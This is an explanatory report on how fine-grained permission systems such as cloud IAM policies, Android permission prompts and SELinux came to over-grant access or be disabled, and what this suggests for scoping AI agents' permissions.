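# Why fine-grained permission systems have failed in practice, and what that predicts for AI agents

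## What is a fine-grained permission system, and what counts as failure?

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines what each person or program may do with its data and devices. Its unit is the permission, the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, such as reading a particular file or deleting records from a particular database. A grant is a decision that gives a person or program one or more permissions. The policy is the whole set of rules about who may do what, and enforcement is the mechanism that blocks whatever the policy does not allow.

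A fine-grained permission system divides access into small units, so that each person or program can be given only what its work requires. Android phones, Linux servers, cloud services and company accounts all have such systems. Developers are now building them for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out using a person's files and accounts. Most of the older systems gradually came to grant more access than the work required, but a few did not.

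### The access matrix

The standard picture of access control is a table. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave it a row for every party that acts (now usually called a subject), a column for every object that needs protection, and in each cell the operations the subject may perform on the object. The access matrix below shows three programs on one person's computer under fine rules, with a coarse rule in the last row.

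| Subject | Calendar | Address book | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar app | read, write | read | none |
| Backup program | read | read | read |
| Photo editor | none | none | read, write |
| *Any of the three, under a coarse rule* | read, write | read, write | read, write |

The fine rules grant eight permissions. The coarse rule, which lets every program do whatever the person who started it may do, grants eighteen, including permission for the photo editor to rewrite the address book. But the coarse rule takes one line to write, while the fine rules require someone who knows how each program works to make a decision for every cell.

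A rule can be coarse along any side of the matrix. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) studied 789 applications on Amazon's cloud, AWS, each built from functions that run separately. In a policy for Amazon's storage service, an asterisk after the service's name grants all 106 of the service's operations. An asterisk in place of the resource's name extends the rule to every resource in the account. A developer can also write one policy for the whole application, which gives every function's row the same entries.

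The same choices arise with AI agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. If the user connects it with an older, coarse-grained access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. A finer-grained token could limit it to reading that one repository. But the user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires it to write code.

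Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so no system stores the whole table. A system can store it by columns, attaching to each object an access list of the subjects that may use it. It can also store it by rows, giving each subject a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each name an object and what the holder may do with it. (Linux instead uses "capabilities" for the pieces into which it divides the powers of the all-powerful administrator account.) Large organisations also group permissions into roles, which are named sets given to everyone who does a certain job, so that the administrator doesn't have to fill in cells one by one.

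The matrix also needs rules about who may change it. In Lampson's scheme, a subject with "owner" access to an object can add entries to that object's column. This kind of control is called discretionary because it is left to the object's owner. Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to everyone, and a file's owner cannot relax it. SELinux, a security extension for Linux, enforces such a policy by labeling every running program and every file and allowing only the combinations of labels that the policy lists.

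### Least privilege and psychological acceptability

Fine-grained permissions aim to give each program and user only the access they need. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this principle, called least privilege, among eight for designing protection, and says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. A photo editor with no access to the address book cannot corrupt it, however bad its bugs, and an attacker who takes over the editor has no access either. Least privilege also shortens investigations, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

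Another of the eight principles is psychological acceptability, which means the interface should be so easy to use that people "routinely and automatically apply the protection mechanisms correctly". Saltzer and Schroeder expected errors wherever a person has to translate a protection goal into a radically different language, as when a manager has to express "the accountant may see the invoices" as a list of database operations.

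These two principles conflict more as permissions get smaller. Smaller permissions can fit a job more closely, but someone has to choose among more of them, in terms further from the ones people think in. Some mistakes in that choice are also harder to notice than others. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people soon detect the fault when a mechanism wrongly refuses access, but a mechanism that wrongly allows access may go unnoticed in normal use. They concluded that a system should refuse access by default.

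The "least set" of permissions depends on how a programmer builds the feature, so an auditor can't simply look it up. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) gives the example of a browser extension that translates web pages. A version that translates only the text a user highlights, and shows the result in an overlay window, might serve many people equally well with far less privilege than a more intrusive design. Finding that version takes effort and a deep understanding of the platform.

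### Who writes the policy

On a phone, the user sets much of the policy by answering approval prompts, which are requests to allow or deny an action before it happens. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) describes Android's underlying rule as multi-party consent, meaning that no action should go ahead unless the user, the app's developer and the platform all agree. Users know their own purposes best, but they seldom know what a permission lets code do. The paper holds that an operating system must not leave technically detailed security decisions to people without the skill to make them.

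In a company, an administrator decides on behalf of other people. On a phone that an employer manages, Android also requires the employer's consent, given through its policy. Administrators have difficulty deciding because they are removed from the work those people do. *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender* (Wang and Yadav, 2019) describes an invented administrator, Elisa, at a Google Cloud customer. She gives a colleague a role with more than two thousand permissions because she does not understand what the colleague needs.

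Developers do not always write narrow rules, even though they know which operations their code calls and often write the policy in the same files as the program. Of the 789 applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta examined, 699 relied solely on one policy shared by all the application's functions, and only 52 relied solely on separate policies for individual functions. According to *Apples and Oranges*, even a technically sophisticated user finds it extremely hard to judge how well an application has minimised its privileges.

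The platform vendor shapes policy less visibly, by deciding which permissions exist and so how fine anyone else's policy can be. It also supplies defaults and ready-made roles. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, a customer who wants the tightest fit can create a custom role but then has to maintain it. Google maintains its predefined roles, adding and removing permissions as its services change, but those roles usually contain permissions the holder has never used. Relying on the vendor carries risk too. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021 Amazon accidentally added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy that should have given its support service only information about the files.

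### Three kinds of failure

A fine-grained permission system can fail even if its code has no bugs and nobody attacks it. The most common failure is over-granting, which means giving a person or program more permissions than the task needs. The holder is then over-privileged. The system still blocks anything outside the grant, so over-granting weakens the protection without removing it.

Sometimes people switch the control off. An administrator whose server software keeps running into SELinux's rules can stop SELinux from enforcing them, and after that even a well-written policy doesn't protect the machine. The vendor may also remove the control from the product, as happened with Java's permission system. Everyone who moves to the new version then loses it, including the minority who used it well.

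These outcomes differ in how easily an outsider can detect them. A vendor announces a withdrawal, and a disabled control shows up in a machine's settings. Over-granting is harder to detect because somebody has to compare the permissions a subject holds with the ones it needs.

The opposite mistake is to grant too little. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, call this under-privilege and point out that it prevents people from doing their duties. They treat access control as "a prediction problem", in which each rule in a policy forecasts which permissions somebody will need. Reducing one kind of error without better information tends to increase the other. There are several competing explanations for why real systems err so far toward granting too much.

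### Measuring the excess

The usual measure of over-granting is a ratio:

usage ratio = permissions used ÷ permissions granted

A ratio of 1 means that the subject used every permission it held. A task manager in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's collection has five functions that work on one database table. Its policy gives every function the same six permissions, which cover searching, reading, adding, updating and deleting records. The researchers analyzed the code and found that each function needs only one. The ratio for each function is therefore 1/6, or about 17%, and the other 83% is excess. The function that lists tasks is also allowed to delete them, so an attacker who gained control of it could destroy the records.

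The share of granted permissions that an account uses can be far lower on large cloud platforms. Google's tool for finding excess permissions compares the permissions an account holds with those it used in the previous 90 days. In a sample record from Google Cloud's documentation, a program's account had used 4 of its 5,069 permissions, or 0.08%.

Such figures are hard to compare across systems because they depend on how the vendor divides access into permissions. If a vendor splits one permission into ten and an account still uses only one of them, the ratio falls although the account can do nothing new. The ratio also depends on whether it is measured for each function or for the whole application. If the task manager's five functions each use a different permission, the application as a whole uses five of its six, and the same policy scores 83% instead of 17%.

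A high ratio of used to granted permissions can also hide a policy that grants too little. If a clerk needs five permissions but has only one and uses it, the ratio is a perfect 1, but the clerk cannot work. Sanders and Yue therefore score policies on two numbers. The first is the share of attempted operations that the policy allowed, which falls when grants are too narrow. The second is the share of all unexercised permissions in the system that the policy granted, which rises when grants are too wide. For policies that combine many attributes of users, resources and circumstances, they rejected the simple ratio, which statisticians call precision, because possible permissions outnumber logged events by many orders of magnitude and dominate the result.

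The ratio also counts every permission equally, though a right to move money is riskier than a right to read a draft. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded access the defences around AI agents leave open, weights each unneeded action by its possible harm. A reversible action that affects only the user's own material, such as reading or drafting, has a weight of 1, and an irreversible action that affects funds or another person has a weight of 27. If there are ten excess permissions of the first kind and one of the second, the more harmful one makes up 9% of a plain count but 73% of the weighted total.

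The usage ratio also doesn't measure how long an agent holds each permission. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message, with each step needing one permission. If the agent receives all three permissions at the start and keeps them, it holds two unneeded permissions at every step, which adds up to six over the task. If it receives each permission when first needed but keeps it afterward, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires with its step, the total is zero. The usage ratio is 1 in all three cases because the agent uses every permission it receives.

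The most serious weakness is in the numerator, where "used" stands in for "needed", because the two differ when a job is rare. Wang and Yadav mention employees on holiday and automated tasks that seldom run. Sonrai Security, which sells cloud security tools, adds disaster recovery in *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions*. The access matrix above contains this mistake. The backup program appears to need only read access because it reads files every day, but if the disk fails it will have to write them back, and the fine-grained rules will stop it.

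A longer observation period helps, and AWS lets the administrator choose how long access must sit idle before it counts as unused. But with a 90-day period, a task that somebody does one day a year falls inside the window only about a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the permissions that only this task requires look like excess. Google tries to fill the gap by predicting further needs from what similar users do, which added one permission to the four in its sample record. It still warns that it cannot guarantee its recommendations will never cut off access somebody needs. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), which presents a method for deriving policies from logs, describes a similar limit. Its sparsest logs covered barely 7% of the possible requests, and an administrator has to decide about the rest.

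Reading a program's code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did, can reveal a need that has not yet arisen. But it misses other needs, such as permission for the log entries that the platform writes on the program's behalf, and the researchers had to add a correction for them. Usage records can also overstate what a program needs. Google Cloud, for example, counts a permission as used when a program only checks whether it has that permission.

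Low usage figures overstate how many permissions are surplus, by an amount that depends on the case. If a hundred of the unused permissions in Google's sample record were needed for rare jobs, the needed share would rise from 0.08% to about 2%, and nearly 5,000 permissions would still be surplus. But if an account has used five of its ten permissions and needs three more for rare jobs, its surplus falls from five permissions to two.

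## Did asking users for permission work on Android?

The owner of an Android phone is usually the person who grants an app access, and a usage ratio does not show whether the owner wanted to. Early versions of Android required owners to approve everything an app requested before they could install it. Since version 6.0, released in 2015, Android has asked about each sensitive kind of access when an app first needs it. Researchers have studied both designs, in several cases by recording what people did on their own phones.

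### The list at installation

Android developers list the permissions an app requires in a manifest file packaged with the app. Under the older design, the app store showed these permissions on a final page before installation, and users could either accept all of them or cancel. They could not, for example, let a messaging app use the camera but keep it out of the address book.

Version 2.2 of Android defined 134 permissions. The store listed each of an app's permissions as a small label under a large heading such as "Phone calls", and showed a longer explanation only to users who tapped. Google asked users for permission at installation because it expected people who saw frequent prompts to start pressing "OK" on all of them.

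In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether this page informed anyone. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements. A month later they watched 25 people near San Francisco choose and install apps on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security.

In the survey, 17% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, 4 of 24 participants (also 17%) looked at them. Another ten knew about the permissions list but ignored it, and the remaining ten (42%) did not know it existed. The researchers left out one other person, who had never installed an app without help. One participant said, "I don't ever pay attention. I just accept and download it."

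Understanding was lower still. The survey asked each respondent what an app could do with each of three randomly chosen permissions. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions, about 3%, got them all right. The marking was strict, since an answer had to include every correct option and no incorrect one, and 53% of the answers included at least one correct option. But the laboratory participants also struggled with an easier test, describing the permissions of an app they had used recently. They got 39% right on average.

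When people misunderstood a permission, they often thought it allowed more than it did. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". In the survey, 35% of the people who saw it knew that it let an app make calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Felt and colleagues suspected that such headings also made people pay less attention, because someone who believes every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to read the details.

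People also found it hard to work out what an app could not do. The researchers asked each laboratory participant whether a familiar app could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. The list names only the permissions an app has requested, so a user can rule out texting only by knowing that Android has a separate permission for it. One participant, who had done some Android programming, did not know whether the permissions were "so fine grained that they make texting a special permission". Finer-grained permissions make this harder, because users have to know about more permissions to notice which ones are missing from the list.

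The study found early signs of habituation, the decline in attention that follows repeated similar prompts. Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but she gradually stopped worrying because so many did. About 90% of apps showed at least one permission warning at the time. But these are a few people's recollections, and the study did not track anyone's attention over time.

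Permissions stopped some installations. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had rejected an app because of its permissions. When interviewers asked for details, only 5 of 25 people could describe such a case, and two of those five had scored very poorly on comprehension. Only two of the 25 had noticed permissions, understood them and acted on them. Felt and colleagues still did not call the system a complete failure. Twenty-two of the 25 read other users' reviews before installing an app, so a few knowledgeable reviewers might protect everyone else.

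Kelley and colleagues interviewed twenty Android users for *A Conundrum of Permissions* (2012) and similarly concluded that few people paid attention to the permissions list and fewer understood it. When they later asked 366 people to rate what mattered in choosing an app, permissions ranked eighth out of eleven factors.

### Why developers requested too much

Even a careful reader of the permission list could not tell which permissions an app needed. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) built a tool called Stowaway to find out. It analyzes an app's code to find the largest set of permissions the app could use, then compares that set with the permissions the app requests.

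The researchers first had to find out which operations required which permissions. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for only 78 methods, the operations a program can call. The researchers therefore modified Android to record every permission check and ran automated tests that covered 85% of the system's interface. They found 1,259 methods that required a permission and six errors in the documentation.

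They then examined 940 apps. In the automated part of the analysis, 323 of 900 apps (36%) requested at least one permission that they could not use. The excess was usually small. Among the over-privileged apps that Stowaway could fully analyse, 56% had one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

Stowaway counts a permission as needed if the code uses it for any purpose. A game that reads the player's location only to choose advertisements would count as needing that permission, although many players might consider the access excessive. The figure of about one-third therefore reflects only permissions that the code never used.

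Developers requested many of these unneeded permissions by mistake. Android has separate permissions for viewing the state of the network and of the Wi-Fi connection, and 71% of the apps that needlessly requested the Wi-Fi permission did need the network one. Other developers misunderstood which app needed the permission. Among apps that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had permission to take the picture. Wrong advice also spread through copied code. One app requested a permission to receive a Wi-Fi notification that required none, and the third result in a Google search for that notification made the same mistake. Some developers also forgot to remove permissions they had used only for testing.

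Developers had one reason to deliberately request permissions an app didn't yet need. Android did not install an update automatically if the new version requested more permissions, so a developer who expected to need a permission later could keep updates automatic by requesting it at the start. Felt and colleagues thought most developers were trying to follow least privilege, and the small number of surplus permissions per app supports that view. Even so, users had to look at longer lists and became used to accepting dangerous permissions that no feature required.

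### From installation to first use

A permission prompt shown while someone is using an app can give context that a list shown at installation lacks. For example, a person who has just pressed the microphone button can guess why the app is requesting microphone access. Felt and several co-authors therefore proposed in 2012 that Android grant most permissions automatically and ask users about only twelve, at the moment of use.

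*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how often Android would prompt users if it asked every time an app requested a protected resource. For a week, 36 people used modified phones as their main phones, and the phones recorded 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day. Most were harmless, such as checks for an internet connection. But the requests that exposed locations, text messages or browsing history still came to about 5,100 per person per day, or one every 17 seconds, which is more than anyone could answer.

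Three-quarters of the requests came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken while they were using the phone, at moments when an app had used one of the twelve permissions. The participants would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, about half of them because the access seemed irrelevant to what the app did. One participant objected, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

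Like iPhones before it, Android 6.0 asks the user the first time an app requests a certain kind of access, then applies the answer to later requests. This compromise reduces thousands of possible prompts to a few, but the answer may not suit every later situation. Someone might let an app read their location to find a nearby restaurant, and the app could then use the same permission to track them for advertising.

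A small experiment in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* shows why people may not foresee apps' background access. Participants watched slideshows of someone using an invented app and said whether they expected it to use the microphone, location or contacts. They were much more likely to expect access after a related action, such as pressing a button, than in the background. Seeing the app use a resource after such an action did not lead them to expect background use later.

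*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) tested how well a user's first answer to a permission request fits later requests. The study followed 131 people for an average of 32 days. Their phones occasionally asked whether they would have allowed an access that had just happened, and participants wanted to block 60% of the requests. Approval at installation would have matched their answers 25% of the time, and asking on first use 84% of the time.

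That is a large improvement, though about one decision in six was still wrong. The researchers had expected a worse result, because they had concluded from their previous study that first-use prompts failed to meet users' expectations more than half the time. They reduced the remaining errors with a program that predicted each person's answers from their earlier ones and from whether the app was visible. It prompted the person only when a prediction was uncertain, and about 95 to 97% of its predictions were correct.

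### What people do when Android asks

Participants in both of Wijesekera's studies answered hypothetically, so saying they would have blocked a request didn't disable any feature. Two later studies, which Google employees worked on, recorded real decisions on people's own phones, where refusing a request could disable something they wanted.

*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) reports a six-week study of 157 people in the United States. The study app detected when someone granted or refused a permission and often asked why right afterward. Participants refused 16% of the requests. About half refused at least once, and women refused about twice as often as men.

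People's reasons for granting or refusing a permission mostly concerned what the app was for. In 68% of the grants that the researchers asked about, people said they wanted to use a feature that required the permission, while 32% cited trust in the developer and only 10% a wish to get rid of the prompt. When people refused, the most common reasons were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that they could grant it later. Each came up in about 40% of refusals, since people could choose several reasons.

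In 10% of grants, participants said immediately afterward that they minded giving the app access. At the end of the study, the researchers described specific kinds of data that apps on participants' phones could already reach, such as photos for an app with storage access. Participants were "not at all comfortable" with the access in 29% of these cases. Bonné and colleagues suggest that some people had not understood what they were granting. A person could easily think that granting "storage" only let the app save files, when it also let the app look through their pictures.

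The second study, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), was much larger. It recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, each of whom took part for 30 days. Participants refused 16.7% of requests. The refusal rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong, and from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone.

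People refused 16 to 17% of real requests, whereas those in the hypothetical studies wanted to block 35% and 60%. The drawbacks of refusing explain part of the gap. The requests also differed, because the hypothetical studies included access that took place out of sight, which people have more reason to dislike. Real prompts appear while the app is on the screen because, as Bonné and colleagues point out, Android does not let an app's background services show them. A prompt on first use therefore tends to appear when people are most likely to agree, and the resulting grant can also cover situations in which they would have refused.

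In the ten-country study, Cao and colleagues asked people after each surveyed decision whether they had expected the request. People refused 27% of unexpected requests and 12% of expected ones. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for permission type and for differences between people and between apps. Refusals were therefore not random, which they probably would have been if people were pressing buttons just to clear the screen.

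The study also gives a reason to ask for permission later. When participants installed an app, they guessed which permissions it would request, and most of their guesses were wrong. For each of the six most common permissions, in at least two-thirds of cases a person expected a request that never came. When a prompt did appear, people said they had expected it 72% of the time. Some of that may be hindsight, but people had also learned more about the app by using it.

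Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests when the app had explained why it needed the permission, compared with 15.4% when it had not. But some apps put the explanation in their own dialog with a "Not now" button, and never trigger Android's prompt if the user presses it. The researchers identified 540 of these refusals and left them out of their rates, so the evidence that explanations reduce refusals is weaker than the rates suggest.

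Including them could reverse the result. The researchers recorded 1,804 explanations that were followed by a decision in Android's own prompt. At a refusal rate of 7.1%, about 130 of those decisions were refusals. Adding the other 540 gives roughly 670 refusals out of 2,340, or more than a quarter. This is a rough estimate, because some of the 540 may be repeated refusals of the same request, but explanations may partly move refusals to an earlier screen instead of preventing them. Explanations can also mislead users, and Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant share of the stated purposes were incorrect.

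### Narrowing the grant without asking more often

After Android 6.0, many of Google's improvements changed what a grant covers and how long it lasts. Users decide only on the permissions that Android classes as dangerous, which appear in eleven groups, such as "Camera" and "Location". Grouping reduces the number of prompts, but it can hide what a user is agreeing to. *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors* (Cao, 2020) describes how later releases tightened the groups, and *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) covers the releases that followed.

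| Android version | Change |
|---|---|
| 8.0 | An app receives only the permissions it has explicitly requested. Previously, a grant of one permission also gave the app any others from the same group that its manifest listed. |
| 9 | Android limits microphone and camera access for apps in the background. Call records get their own group, separate from "Phone". |
| 10 | Users can let an app read their location only while they are using the app. |
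| 11 | Users can grant location, microphone or camera access for one occasion. Android removes permissions from apps that people have stopped using. |
| 12 | A privacy dashboard lists which apps have access to what, and an indicator appears when an app uses the microphone or camera. |

People used narrower permissions when Android offered them. About 11% of participants in the ten-country study had Android 10, and two-thirds of the times they granted location access, they limited it to while the app was open. They refused location requests about as often as people with older versions did (17% compared with 15%), so they mostly chose the new option instead of full access, not instead of refusing. The option also addressed the weakness of first-use prompts, because people could allow the use they saw without allowing background use.

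Participants in Cao and colleagues' study also said they would have preferred a temporary grant for 24% of the surveyed grants. People who felt less comfortable about a grant were more likely to want a time limit. Android 11 introduced its one-time option after the researchers had collected their data.

Removing permissions from unused apps requires no decision from the user, which helps because people forget what they have granted. Prange and colleagues studied 132 mostly young Europeans for two weeks in the spring of 2022, when Android 12 was the newest version. The participants each had about 99 apps, which together held about 280 permissions. When the researchers asked whether an app had a permission that it did have, participants correctly said yes 49% of the time, wrongly said no 21% of the time, and didn't know 30% of the time.

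Few people would regularly check 280 grants by hand. Most participants had opened Android's permission manager, but 84 of the 132 used it less than once a month. Of the 20 people with Android 12, 11 had never heard of the privacy dashboard. When people did look, they often made several changes in a short time. Prange and colleagues recorded 1,802 permission removals in two weeks, although Android may have made some of these when a one-time grant ended or an app went unused. The most common reason people gave for removing a permission was that they didn't need the feature, ahead of privacy concerns.

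Pickers go further by replacing the permission with a choice the user was going to make anyway. When a user wants to send a photo, Android's photo picker displays the library, and the app receives only the pictures the user selects. An app can also have Android open the address book and return a single contact. The user doesn't have to understand a permission or predict how the app will behave, because choosing a photo or contact grants the app access to it.

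Roesner and colleagues had proposed building permission into ordinary actions by 2012, before the picker existed, and Felt and colleagues recommended this as a possible way to avoid prompts altogether. The apps in Felt's 2011 study that opened the phone's own camera worked on the same principle, though their developers had also requested the camera permission unnecessarily.

Pickers cannot replace every grant. Wijesekera and colleagues objected that apps use sensitive resources too often to tie each use to a tap, and that many legitimate uses do not start with the user. A navigation app has to follow a moving car and a backup app has to copy new photos overnight, so apps like these still need a lasting grant.

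Google also put pressure on developers through its app store. From 2019 it allowed only the user's default messaging or calling app to access text messages and call records, with some exceptions. It also began to warn developers whose apps requested permissions that similar apps managed without, a comparison users cannot make from a single prompt.

### Did the prompts fail?

Someone who expected users to enforce least privilege would call Android's permission requests a failure. In the two studies of real decisions, people approved about five requests in six. They were unhappy with some of those approvals immediately, and with more of them once they learned what the access included. By 2022, participants in Prange's study could identify only about half of the permissions their apps held.

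But a high approval rate is weak evidence on its own. If apps mostly request access for features that people want, then people should approve most requests. The 2017 comparison by Wijesekera and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people refuse the right ones. It judged both designs against the same people's answers, and the match rose from 25% to 84%. The ten-country study also suggests that people refuse selectively, since they refused unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones.

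The cause of the improvement is harder to identify because Android 6.0 changed several things at once. It asked for permission at the moment of use, let people refuse one permission and still keep the app, and let them change their minds later. Under the older design, refusing meant giving up the app. Some of the inattention that Felt and colleagues observed may have been sensible, because a person who had already decided to install an app had little use for a list they could not change. Bonné's participants said in 40% of their refusals that they could always grant the permission later, which suggests that reducing the consequences of refusal mattered as well as providing context.

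The claim that people pay more attention when prompts are rare has less support, because none of these studies varied the number of prompts to see whether attention changed. Participants in the ten-country study made about 21 permission decisions in a month, compared with the thousands a day that asking every time would have required. Among Americans, the refusal rate fell from 16% in the 2017 study to 12% in the ten-country study, which could reflect habituation, better-behaved apps or differences between the two groups of volunteers. The later study's overall rate was 16.7%, but this is weak evidence against habituation because the 2017 study included only people in the United States.

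Prompts help least when apps use their permissions while nobody is looking at the phone. Users can't answer a prompt while the screen is off, and when they answer one earlier, they can't foresee every later use. Limiting background access and removing permissions from unused apps protects users then without requiring their attention.

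## Why did Linux administrators loosen or switch off SELinux?

Android prompts a phone's owner to decide about each app, but SELinux almost never prompts anyone. Specialists write its rules in advance, and an administrator often first learns of a rule when it stops a program from working. The administrator can then fix the mismatch, add a broader rule or, as many people online recommended, switch off enforcement for the whole machine.

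### How SELinux decides

Linux's ordinary file permissions usually let a program do whatever its user can do. SELinux adds a second check based on the labels of processes (running programs), files and other resources such as network ports. A label has several parts, but most rules use only the part called the type. In SUSE's *Understanding SELinux Basics* (2026), a guide to that company's version of Linux, the web server runs with the type `httpd_t`, and the pages in its standard folder have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. A rule that lets the server read its pages looks like this:

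`allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t : file { getattr open read };`

An SELinux rule specifies the type of the process, the type of the resource, the kind of resource and the operations it allows. Linux checks the ordinary permissions first. If they allow the access, SELinux still blocks it unless a rule matches. The people who write the policy therefore have to predict everything a program legitimately does, rather than the attacks it might face.

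### One refused web page

SUSE's guide gives the example of an administrator who keeps a website in a new folder, `/srv/wwwcustom`, instead of the standard `/srv/www`. SELinux stops the web server from reaching the home page and logs the following details.

| Detail in the log entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | `getattr` | Look up a file's properties, such as its size |
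| Program | `httpd-prefork` | The web server |
| Type of the program | `httpd_t` | The web server's usual type |
| Type of the file | `var_t` | A general type, not the one for web pages |
| Permissive | 0 | SELinux blocked the access and did not merely log it |

The policy has no entry for the new folder, `/srv/wwwcustom`, so its files are labeled with a general type that the web server has no permission to use. The best solution is to correct the label. The administrator runs one command to add a line to the policy that assigns the type for web pages to files in the folder, and a second to relabel the existing files. The server gets access to that folder and nothing else. This takes only two commands, but the administrator has to know that the label is the problem and find the right type in a long list.

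Administrators can use a tool called audit2allow without such knowledge, because it turns log entries into allow rules. It would turn this entry into `allow httpd_t var_t : file getattr;`. The server would then fail at the next step, opening the file, so the administrator would have to repeat the process or let the server run unblocked for a while to log everything it needs. The finished rules would let the server read any file of type `var_t` on the machine that its ordinary permissions allow. Reshetova, Bonazzi and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing SEAndroid Policies in the Wild*, found that phone makers also relied too much on general types, and suggested audit2allow as one likely reason.

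SUSE warns that audit2allow works "mechanically", without accounting for context or intent. Some denials record attacks that SELinux stopped, and the tool would write rules to allow those too.

The quickest fix is `setenforce 0`, which puts the whole machine in permissive mode, where SELinux logs violations but blocks nothing. The website works immediately, but every other service on the machine loses its SELinux protection. SUSE's troubleshooting instructions begin with this command, because a program that starts working in permissive mode must have had a problem with SELinux. The administrator should then switch enforcement back on and find the cause, but the website is already working and finding the cause is the difficult part. The administrator could instead make only the web server permissive, which leaves the other services protected, but would first have to look up the server's SELinux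 type.

Disabling SELinux entirely is harder to undo than switching it to permissive mode. Files created while SELinux is off have no labels, according to Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*, so an administrator who wants to turn it back on must first run the machine in permissive mode and relabel the files, or the machine may fail to start. For this reason, AWS's *Option to disable SELinux for AL2023* recommends permissive mode to customers who want to turn SELinux off.

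### The retreat from the strict policy

The US National Security Agency (NSA) released SELinux in December 2000. Loscocco (2000) called it a prototype and a starting point for discussion in *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site*. SELinux came with an example policy that put privileged system programs into separate compartments, each with only the permissions it needed. The rules applied even to programs running with an administrator's full powers.

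Fedora, a free version of Linux sponsored by the company Red Hat, tried a strict policy of this kind in test releases of Fedora Core 2 in 2004. In *please try SELinux again*, Walters (2004) reported hearing from Red Hat colleagues that a high percentage of Fedora's developers, who were among the people best placed to fix the policy, had disabled SELinux during the second test. In *Announcing the third test release of Fedora Core 2*, Daniels (2004) quoted the release announcement, which said that SELinux was now off by default.

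Walsh (2004), in *What is SELinux targeted policy?*, explained that the test had exposed hundreds of problems in the policy, and that SELinux conflicted with the system whenever users customised their machines in ways its developers had not expected. Individual bugs could be fixed, but no single strict policy could suit every machine when people set them up so differently.

Fedora Core 3 replaced it with a "targeted" policy, which restricted nine network services, including the web server, and left most other processes "unconfined", meaning limited only by ordinary Linux permissions. Administrators could exempt one of the nine services and keep the others restricted. Linux Journal's *What's New in Fedora Core 3 SE Linux* reported that SELinux was now on by default.

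Writing rules for even nine services took a lot of work. Edge (2004), in *Inside SELinux on Fedora Core 3*, examined the rules for a program that keeps the computer's clock accurate. Those rules had to cover, among other things, each type of file the program used, its network port, its source of random numbers and its right to change its own priority. One reader commented that each program's developers could supply its rules, since they know best what it does. Another replied that developers would be too generous to their own software, and that Red Hat staff and an NSA reviewer were already checking each change. A third pointed out that once someone has written good rules, everyone can use them.

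Fedora's policy grew as its maintainers covered more programs. Reshetova and colleagues counted 102,645 allow rules and 802 types for processes in the policy for Fedora 22, released in 2015. Android's reference policy had 4,096 rules. The Fedora policy also had 293 switches, called booleans, each of which turns on a prepared set of rules for a common need. An administrator can use a boolean without writing any rules, but has to know that it exists.

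### How many people left it on?

The best-known figures come from Fedora's hardware survey, Smolt, which in February 2008 showed SELinux enabled on 162,262 of 347,347 registered machines, or 46.7%. Morris (2008), in *SELinux smolt stats*, objected that the total included machines running older versions of Fedora and other Linux distributions, although the survey had collected SELinux data only since Fedora 8. The next day Morris reported that SELinux was enabled on 94% of Fedora 8 machines.

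The 94% is more credible, because those machines had reported the setting from the beginning. But missing answers do not fully explain the lower figure. By Morris's count, only 136,719 machines ran versions that reported the setting, fewer than the 162,262 that supposedly had SELinux enabled. Either some other machines reported it too, or the survey miscounted. Morris wrote that it was not clear what the numbers meant.

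Sundaram (2010), in *Developers of packages please pay attention to selinux labeling*, reported that the figure was 68.9% by July 2010 but noted that the survey had gaps. Sundaram was answering a developer who had written, "Nobody I know enables SELinux." Both could have been right, because experienced developers change their machines more and so run into the rules more often than people who keep the standard setup.

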